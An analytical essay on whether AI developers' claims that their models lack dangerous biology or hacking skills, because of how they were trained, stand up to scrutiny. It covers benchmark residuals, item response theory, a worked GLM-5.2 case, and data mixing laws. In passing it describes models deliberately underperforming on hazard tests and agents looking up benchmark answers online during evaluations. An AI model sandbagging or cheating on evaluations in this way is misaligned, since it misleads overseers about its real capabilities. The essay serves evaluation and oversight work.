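# How pretraining data and post-training choices leave AI models weaker in some dangerous skills

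## How a model is trained, and the argument a developer makes from it

Companies that build large AI models test them for skills that could help someone cause serious harm, chiefly in biology and computer hacking. A model that does well on ordinary tests of science, mathematics and programming can still do worse on these than its general ability would suggest. Its developer may then argue that the model lacks the skill because it never learned the subject in training. This will sometimes be true, but it is also the explanation a company would prefer, so an outside *reviewer* (an auditor, a government institute or a regulator) has to decide how far to believe it. To do that, the reviewer needs to know something about where a model's skills come from.

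### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers train the model in stages, adjusting the weights in each one. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, describe each stage by its data, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and its number of steps. Each stage after the first starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

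*Pretraining* comes first and takes up most of the steps. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In symbols, training lowers

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives that token. The sum runs over every token, so a subject that makes up a thousandth of the text contributes about a thousandth of the terms. This is why the *pretraining mixture* matters: the shares and absolute amounts of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and so on. The developer picks the sources, filters them, and decides how often to repeat the good ones. A small share need not be a small amount, though. A thousandth of fifteen trillion tokens is still fifteen billion tokens,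 which is a lot of biology. *Controllable AI* (2026) locates the bulk of a model's general capabilities in this stage, and describes the result as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any task.

Many developers now finish pretraining with *mid-training*, in which they give more weight to selected data, often code and mathematics, while keeping some general text. In controlled experiments, Liu and colleagues pretrained small models (70 million to 410 million parameters) on web text, added one of five specialised mixtures partway through, and then fine-tuned each model on several subjects. The gains were in the subject that matched the mixture. In the largest model, the error on Python was 2.264 with web text alone, 2.091 with the code mixture, and 2.274 with the mathematics mixture.

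On subjects that did not match the added data, the error mostly changed very little, sometimes falling and sometimes rising slightly. On a set of science questions, the model that saw only web text had an error of 3.271, compared with 3.261 with extra code and 3.277 with a mixture of instruction-style tasks. These models are tiny by current standards, and prediction error is only loosely tied to skill, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. But they do suggest how a gap could open without much forgetting. If a developer improves a model's code and mathematics, its general scores could rise too while its skill in a neglected subject stays roughly the same. The timing of the added data mattered as well as the quantity. When Liu and colleagues introduced code early in the training of a 160-million-parameter model, its error on Python was 2.205, and when they introduced the same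 share late, it was 2.374.

*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers written by people or other models. The developer chooses which tasks the examples cover and what a good answer looks like. *Controllable AI* holds that this stage brings out and formats abilities the model already has more than it teaches new ones. If this is generally true, it supports the developer's explanation, because a subject missing from pretraining would usually stay missing.

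Reinforcement learning comes next, and the model learns from its own attempts. It produces an output $x$, the output receives a reward $R(x)$, and training raises the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an automatic check supplies the reward. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how this was done for the open model of the same name. A program compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran code against test cases, giving a reward only if the code passed every test. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the appeal of this method. When every task has an unambiguous check, the developer does not need to train a second model to judge the answers, and so avoids that model's mistakes.

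At this stage, the developer chooses a collection of *RL environments*, which are sets of tasks with tools and an automatic grader. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists environments for terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, code, "STEM", safety and chat. Neither laboratory biology nor offensive security appears by name. However, "STEM" could include a good deal of biology, and software engineering overlaps with some of what a hacker does, so the list alone does not establish that training left these skills out.

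The time each attempt takes also affects which tasks developers use for training. NVIDIA's developers gave software engineering its own stage when they trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), because attempts at those tasks took much longer to generate and would have held up the rest of the training. A wet-lab experiment takes far longer still, because the cells need days to grow, and no program can grade the result in the meantime. Developers therefore probably do less reinforcement learning on laboratory work than on code, at least outside simulations. This reasoning is weaker for hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked.

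The stages also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of reinforcement learning famous, was trained on example answers, then with reinforcement learning, then on new examples picked from the model's own best outputs, and then with reinforcement learning again. The results of one stage can also affect the next. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, built its model Composer 2 by continuing the pretraining of an open model on code-heavy data and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower error after the first phase led to better performance after the second. A developer who says "we did not train it on that" could be talking about any of four or five rounds of training, and a subject left out of one round may have been included in another.

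### General benchmarks and hazard tests

General benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro (a large set of exam-style questions) and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), measure ordinary, useful ability. Analysts often combine many such results into a single *general capability score*. A *hazard test* measures a skill that could help someone do serious damage. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, include troubleshooting virology experiments and predicting how proteins will function. Some newer tests are meant to resemble laboratory work more closely. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra work through a simulated laboratory workflow, altering the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and designing an assessment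 to validate its first findings.

Hazard tests are slow and expensive. Biologists or security experts have to design them, and testers need time with the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most of these tests. General benchmarks cost much less, and developers run them anyway. So safety frameworks (companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks) tend to use general ability to filter which models get hazard tests.

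Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats general benchmark results as "leading indicators" of dangerous skills. The company screens its most advanced models on benchmarks in six areas, including scientific and mathematical reasoning, tool use, and advanced software engineering. It repeats the screening during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training, and before release. Only a model that shows frontier ability goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers may fine-tune it or give it better tools to see what it can do at its best. Microsoft screens first to get early warning and to avoid running weapons evaluations on models that don't need them, since many of its models are designed for speed. It calls general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator currently available, and intends to move to more direct tests as those mature.

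Other frameworks use general ability in a similar way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a new risk analysis when the company publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends reserving costly tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses.

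All this assumes that general ability and dangerous ability rise together, which they do only roughly. Vanschoren worries that a model could look unremarkable on general benchmarks and still be dangerous, because a test of general reasoning may not reveal that the model can put together hazardous biological information. The case here is the opposite one, a model whose hazard score has not kept up with its high general scores. Under the European code, a developer can skip independent external testing if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model already judged acceptable. To count, the model must score no higher than the reference, apart from minor increases, on both general and risk-specific benchmarks. A model that has plainly become more capable overall therefore does not qualify, even if its biology result is weak.

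### The argument from training

Suppose a reviewer estimates a new model's score on a hazard test from its general capability score, by comparison with earlier models, and the developer reports a lower score. That shortfall is the *domain gap*. The developer explains it by saying that the model learned mostly from code and mathematics and had no training in the test's subject.

A similar pattern has already appeared in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains over Claude Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. It also reports that the new model did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the company's threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. The two comparisons use different baselines, so they don't measure a gap between domains, but they show how a model can improve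 on general tests while keeping particular weaknesses in biology. Those weaknesses are part of the reason Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5 below that threshold.

Spelled out, the developer's reply has four premises:

1. The model's score on the hazard test really is below what its general ability predicts.
2. Training of this kind produces a deficit of this size.
3. No other cause explains the low score as well.
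4. The developer did train this model in this way.

If all four hold, the reviewer has good reason to conclude that the model lacks the skill because of how it was trained. That conclusion supports the larger claim that the model is safe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable) often rest on the model's inability to do the dangerous thing. A low hazard score is the direct evidence for that inability. The account of training is meant to make the score believable when it looks odd beside the model's other results.

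Each premise can fail on its own. If the prediction was too high, there is no shortfall to explain. The words "of this size" in premise 2 matter because training on little biology might explain a small shortfall but not a large one. The explanation also depends on how narrow the training was. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor agreed that the aim with Composer was to dedicate every bit of the model's weights to one specific problem, and a model built like that could well be poor at virology. But the label "coding model" is used loosely. OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a coding-focused model and still treated it as "High" capability in biology, as it had other recent models. That was a decision about safeguards and doesn't prove that the model was strong in biology, but it does show that OpenAI didn't consider the focus on code enough reason to set the biological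 risk aside.

Most of the risk in this argument comes from premise 3. A model that has the skill can still score low if it refuses the questions, deliberately underperforms, or is tested with weak *elicitation*. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, a larger token budget or further training. Under the European code, developers should guard against deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation, and put at least as much effort into elicitation as a relevant attacker could. Lighter safeguards may be reasonable if the model lacks the skill, but if testers missed it, a more patient user will find it after release, with only those lighter safeguards in place.

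A developer can also produce a low score through selective reporting. It could run a dozen biology tests, publish the four worst results, and attribute them to how the model was trained. Even when a developer isn't being selective on purpose, it may publish too little for readers to judge its claim. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives the example of Google DeepMind's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared results from only six multiple-choice tests. It gave no human scores for comparison and didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion.

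Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of how it trained a model. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes the pretraining data as "large, diverse datasets", which could mean data with a lot of biology in it or very little. Some developers of open models publish full tables of their data mixtures. Companies have commercial reasons for saying little, and Anthropic's policy lists training methods among the things it may redact from its public risk reports. The same policy requires a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that could automate AI research, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for a review, though Anthropic says it is working towards making reviews a regular practice. Companies don't always have much of an internal check either. Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve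 developers and gave seven of them zero for the involvement of internal audit.

The same organisation chooses the training data, runs the hazard test, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, publishes the score and explains it. This arrangement can go wrong even if everyone is honest. A team that expects a model to be weak in biology, because it knows what the model was trained on, has less reason to doubt low first results and may stop testing there.

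## What counts as a domain gap, and how to measure one

A model that scores 40% on a hacking test may be weak at hacking, but it may also be weak at everything, or the test may be so hard that 40% is a good result. Only the first would be a domain gap. In statistical terms, the gap is a *residual*, which is what is left of an observation after subtracting the prediction:

$$\text{residual} = \text{observed score} - \text{predicted score}$$

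A model has a domain gap when its residual is negative, meaning it scores lower than its general ability predicts. If a model scores 40% on a test where models of similar general ability usually score 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points, but it would be only 2 points if those models usually scored 42%. Premise 1 is difficult to establish mainly because the expected score is hard to predict.

### Why one number predicts so many scores

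Prediction is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. It compared the model rankings from each pair of 15 benchmarks, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests. It was not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

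Some of this agreement only reflects models improving over time. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A reviewer usually compares models released within months of each other, where the agreement is probably weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) splits the data by period. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering, a single factor accounted for 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't establish a trend, but if the drop is real, general scores are becoming a worse guide to the models reviewers now have to judge.

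To turn the correlation into a prediction, researchers use item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

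$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all known scores at once. No model has a score on every benchmark, but enough models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

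Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. That is impressive for one number per model, but the formula was fitted to these same scores, and predicting results on a new test would be harder. Epoch publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

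The slope affects how large a gap in ability looks when it is measured in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and 25%. The same ten-point drop in ECI therefore lowers the predicted score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a developer who reports being "20 points below expectations" could mean a large deficit in ability or a small one.

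One way round this is to work in log-odds. The odds of a score $s$ are $s/(1-s)$, so a model that gets 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

On the log-odds scale, a benchmark score rises linearly with ability. A rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 60%, because it halves the number of mistakes. Dividing a residual in log-odds by the benchmark's slope gives a shortfall in points of ability, which a reviewer can compare across tests.

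Residuals also vary by chance. In Epoch's current statistical model, scores on a benchmark vary around the predicted score $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's own noise level. Epoch starts by assuming that $\sigma_b$ is about 0.1 for a typical benchmark. If so, scores for AI models predicted to get 50% have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and roughly one model in six will fall short by at least that much by chance. A developer who runs a dozen independent tests should expect about two such shortfalls by chance.

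The general score is uncertain as well. Epoch AI put Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 145.6 in its spring 2026 data, with a range from 142.4 to 152.1. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, the predicted score is about 35% at the bottom of that range and 80% at the top. An observed score of 50% could therefore indicate a serious gap or be better than expected.

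### Differences that one number misses

These indices simplify a model's abilities to a single number. Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks where their formula predicted scores poorly. It underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text with images.

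Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* addresses the same question using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The largest component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation, so it seems to reflect general capability. The second component gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. GPT-5 scored lowest.

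How much this tells us about training is debatable. The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data, and the article links it to Anthropic's apparent priorities without direct evidence from the training data. But it bears on premise 2, which depends on whether the world is "deep" or "contingent", in the article's terms. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance everywhere, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a contingent world, skills are separate, and general scores rise together because developers work on many skills at once. A model that is excellent at code and poor at virology would be suspicious in a deep world but unremarkable in a contingent one. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, which seems about right.

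Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also provides something close to a ready-made residual. It keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from one subject alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used this method and found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general scores suggested, and worse in mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score, a smaller gap than in earlier models. If gaps in hazardous subjects can narrow in the same way, a reviewer should check that a gap still exists before applying an earlier explanation of it to a new version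 of a model.

Epoch's general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to measure hacking. Keeping the two sets mostly separate makes a gap easier to measure. When a general score includes the hazard test, a bad result on that test also lowers the hazard score predicted from it, which hides part of the shortfall. This overlap is unavoidable for mathematics and software engineering, because their benchmarks are a subset of the general ones.

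The domain scores compare models with other models, and Epoch scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If all developers neglected laboratory biology equally, every model would be poor at it but none would show a gap, because the prediction would already reflect the neglect. A developer therefore can't explain a negative residual by pointing to a practice the whole industry shares. It has to show that it trained this model on less of the subject than its competitors did theirs, or in a way that taught less.

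### A worked example

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which means anyone can download its weights. The assessment is useful here because it covers science, software and hacking, gives standard errors, and includes a test that nobody outside CAISI had seen.

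ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then builds the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reproducing a crash, through reading and writing memory at will, to running any code the attacker likes. CAISI reports the percentage of flags captured. CAISI's other hacking test, CTF-Archive, contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string.

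The general tests include GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, which are sets of hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified. In PortBench, the unpublished test, a model has to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. The table compares GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, with a rough standard error calculated from CAISI's figures.

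| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4% | 95.5% | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5% | 79.0% | 0.25 ± 0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 75.3% | 81.0% | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| PortBench | Software (not public) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | 21.4% | 40.7% | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking | 39.3% | 70.5% | 1.3 ± 0.2 |

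On GPQA, for instance, GLM-5.2 has odds of 10.6 to 1 and GPT-5.5 has odds of 21.2 to 1. The ratio is 2, and the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7.

CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory, which has no slopes. A model of ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$. Subtracting one model's log-odds from another's cancels the difficulty and leaves only the difference in ability. If a single ability explained all the results, every row would show about the same number. The numbers here are illustrative, because the rule strictly applies to individual tasks that a model either solves or doesn't. The numbers here are averages over tasks of mixed difficulty, and ExploitBench, PortBench and SWE-bench Verified all give partial credit. Even with these limitations, the range from 0.25 to 1.6 is wide.

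Suppose a reviewer had only the three public tests of science and software. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of about 0.4 on those tests and by 1.1 on the two hacking tests. The apparent hacking deficit is 0.7, so the model's odds of success on the hacking tests are half what the reviewer would predict. A developer could plausibly explain this by saying that it trained the model on science and code and left out offensive security.

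The PortBench result undermines this explanation, because GLM-5.2 is 1.6 behind on it, a gap at least as large as those on the hacking tests, and PortBench involves no hacking. Averaging PortBench with the other three general tests shrinks the deficit from 0.7 to 0.4, so one extra test can remove nearly half of the gap. A reviewer who based the prediction on PortBench alone would conclude that GLM-5.2 was *better* at hacking than expected.

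PortBench deserves extra weight because Z.ai could not have trained on its tasks. CAISI cites it when commenting on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On this test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The public tests may therefore overstate the model's ability. Alternatively, GLM-5.2 could struggle with long tasks that require planning and tool use, and PortBench and the hacking tests may demand more of this than the science questions do. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, but neither involves a lack of training in hacking.

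CAISI's combined ratings don't show a hacking deficit either. They put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capabilities and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. CAISI fitted the two scales separately and both carry error, so the difference doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 is especially good at hacking. But it is the opposite of what one would expect from the public science and software scores.

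The result also depends on the comparison model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (38.1%) but far lower on CTF-Archive (48.4%). If GLM-5.2 is compared with Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5, its difference on CTF-Archive falls from 1.3 to about 0.4, while its difference on SWE-bench Verified rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The gap would then appear to be in software and exploit development. Fitting an index to dozens of models reduces this problem because the prediction no longer depends on a single model's strengths.

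Testers can also create a gap by working harder to get high scores on some tests than on others. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. If testers use the developer's preferred prompt on the general tests and a standard one on the hazard tests, only the general score goes up.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why it is hard to design a test that avoids this. If all the questions have similar difficulty, the test distinguishes models well near that level but barely distinguishes them elsewhere. Spreading out the difficulties widens the range of ability the test can measure but leaves few questions at each level, so the results become noisy.

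Saturated general tests can make a model look as if it has a domain gap. If one model is better than another at everything but both score around 97% on the general tests, they seem equal. A hazard test that isn't saturated shows the true difference between them, so the weaker model appears to have a deficit specific to the hazardous subject. A similar effect may affect GLM-5.2's comparison with GPT-5.5. The mathematics tests would add little to the table above because GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on all three. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on one, which makes its log-odds infinite.

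Item response theory doesn't make up for a test's lack of hard questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* applies a one-parameter item response model to 192 test-takers on 89 command-line tasks. The model predicts held-out results very well, ranking a random success above a random failure about 92% of the time. But 22 of the test-takers each got the same result on every task, so the model can't give a finite estimate of their ability.

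The ceiling can be well below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 software vulnerabilities, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the attack that the test demands. A model that scores 60% may therefore be close to perfect. Saturated hazard tests can also conceal a difference in hacking ability. According to the same article, early comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview relied partly on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum. On newer ones, including ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks.

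*Contamination* means that a model has had access to a test's questions or answers, either in training or while taking the test. When CAISI read the logs of its own evaluations, it found agents solving challenges on Cybench, another hacking test, by looking up answers or walkthroughs online. Agents can also find answers to SWE-bench Verified, because its bugs come from real software and newer versions of the code contain the fixes. A developer can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks without copying their questions. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would inflate those models' general scores.

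Contamination of either test affects the residual. An inflated general score raises the predicted hazard score and produces a false gap, while leaked hazard questions raise the actual hazard score and hide a real gap. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public, so a reviewer can't rule out that leaked questions are hiding a gap in GLM-5.2. The best evidence for premise 1 would be a private general test paired with a private hazard test, but CAISI's assessment has only one of the two.

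### Gaps against rivals and lags in time

Many reported "gaps" are comparisons with a stronger model. For example, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tests, while top US models averaged 76.2%. We can't tell from those two figures alone what a model of Kimi K3's general ability should have scored.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, shows the difference between trailing a rival and having a domain gap. When CAISI tested it in April 2026, it solved about 32% of CTF-Archive, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. But it was also weaker overall. CAISI rated it 800 and GPT-5.5 1260, on a scale where every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. GPT-5.4 mini, with a similar rating of 749, also solved 32%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well at hacking as its general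 ability predicted, so there was no domain gap for its training to explain. However, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated its full score using item response theory.

A different set of general tests would have produced a gap. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. On the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Opus 4.6 solved 46% of CTF-Archive. A reviewer who relied on DeepSeek's general results would have expected V4 Pro to score near 46%, seen it score 32%, and looked in the training data for the cause of the 14-point gap.

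Kimi K2 Thinking is a less clear case. CAISI found in November 2025 that it nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro (89.3% against 89.8%) and came close on GPQA (83.8% against 86.9%), but scored only 40.0% on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The scores were much closer on CVE-Bench, which involves attacking web applications, with Kimi at 50.5% and GPT-5 at 65.6%. That is a difference of 0.6 in log-odds, slightly less than on one of the mathematics tests. GPT-5 may also have been unusually good at Cybench, since Claude Opus 4 matched GPT-5 on CVE-Bench but scored only 46.9% on Cybench.

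A comparison with gpt-oss, a weaker open-weight model from OpenAI, gives stronger evidence. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of CAISI's eight benchmarks but did worse on Cybench, where gpt-oss scored 49.5%. That seems to be a real shortfall, though Cybench has only 40 tasks, so the two models are about four tasks apart. Kimi K2 Thinking probably had a modest weakness in capture-the-flag challenges, but the CVE-Bench result gives little reason to think it was weaker at hacking in general.

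Governments often express gaps in months instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, pairs each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed similarly. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, which put it four months behind. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. The institute couldn't tell whether the model stalled there because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, the same ambiguity as in PortBench.

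A lag in months is useful to people who have to prepare defences, but it measures the size of a gap poorly. If the leading model suddenly improves, the distance in ability jumps immediately while the lag barely changes. A lag in hacking is a domain gap only if it exceeds the same model's lag in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's hacking index. Epoch AI reported an average general lag of four months for leading open-weight models in the first months of 2026, so hacking looks two or three months worse. But the general figure averages several earlier models, while the hacking figure describes a single later one. For Chinese models since 2023, Epoch AI found an average general lag of seven months, which would leave no hacking deficit. CAISI's ratings put GLM-5.2 six months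 behind overall and four months behind in hacking, which suggests a slight strength in hacking.

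## What code-heavy and mathematics-heavy pretraining does to other knowledge

If a reviewer has checked the numbers and the gap is real, the explanation depends on premise 2, that this kind of training produces a deficit of this size. For pretraining, researchers can test this fairly directly by training the same model on several data mixtures and comparing the results. Most of their experiments suggest that models trained on a lot of code lose some factual knowledge, but at ordinary shares of code the loss looks too small to explain a big gap.

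### Why subjects compete

A developer with a budget of ten trillion tokens who adds a trillion tokens of code has to drop a trillion tokens of other data. Even if the budget were unlimited, code and other subjects would still compete for space in the model, because its fixed number of weights can only store so much.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, describe this competition with a simple theory. They treat each subject as a long list of facts and skills ordered by how often they come up, with a few very common items and many rare ones. A model with limited capacity reduces its error most by learning the common items and leaving out the rest. Subjects share many of their common items, since grammar, basic logic and arithmetic are useful in all of them. Rarer items, such as the temperature at which a particular enzyme works, seldom help with other subjects, such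 as Python programming.

If this is right, extra code makes rare programming knowledge more worth storing, and the model loses its rarest biology knowledge first. It could then keep textbook biology but lose obscure details.

Reasoning patterns hold up better than facts because a model can learn them from almost any text. Checking a calculation in a physics problem, for example, is much like checking one in an accounting problem. But a fact such as someone's birthplace appears only in documents about that person, and models rarely learn a fact from seeing it once. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) reports that every set of knowledge questions it tested favoured larger models, while every set of code questions favoured more data. Adding code generally increased the error on knowledge questions, though MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was an exception.

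### Predicting error from the mixture

A *data mixing law* is a formula that predicts a model's error in one subject from the shares of all the subjects in its training data. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this one:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

$L_i$ is the model's prediction error on unseen text from subject $i$. The mixture has $M$ subjects, and $r_j$ is the share of subject $j$, so the shares add up to 1. The constant $c_i$ is the error that no change of mixture can remove, and $k_i$ sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient $t_{ij}$ measures how training on subject $j$ affects subject $i$, and a negative value means that the training helps.

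As an example with invented values, suppose the coefficients for biology error are −4 for biology data and 0 for code. Moving one percentage point of the mixture from biology to code then raises the exponent by 0.04, so the removable part of the biology error grows by about 4%. If code helped biology a little, with a coefficient of −1, that part would grow by about 3%.

Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages, then used it to predict the error on eight others. On code, the predictions were off by 0.04 on average, while a simple guess would have been off by 0.88. In a separate test with five broad kinds of text, most of the coefficients between different kinds were close to zero, meaning that a model's error on one kind depended mainly on how much of that kind it had seen. One exception was symbolic data, which included code and mathematics and increased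 the error on prose.

A formula with the right shape can still give bad predictions if its coefficients are wrong. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that existing methods for choosing mixtures set theirs inaccurately. Ye's law also applies only to one model size and one total number of tokens at a time, a restriction that *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) set out to remove. Dai and Zheng's theory includes both quantities. In the notation used above, their formula is

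$$L_i \approx c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i\,(D\,r_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

Here $x_i$ is how far down subject $i$'s list the model's capacity reaches, which depends on the model's size and on every subject's share. $D$ is the total number of training tokens, so $D\,r_i$ is the number from subject $i$. $E_i$ is the error the developer can't remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. The first term represents competition for capacity, and the second represents how much training the model has had. On 64 models with a billion parameters each, the formula's average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier law.

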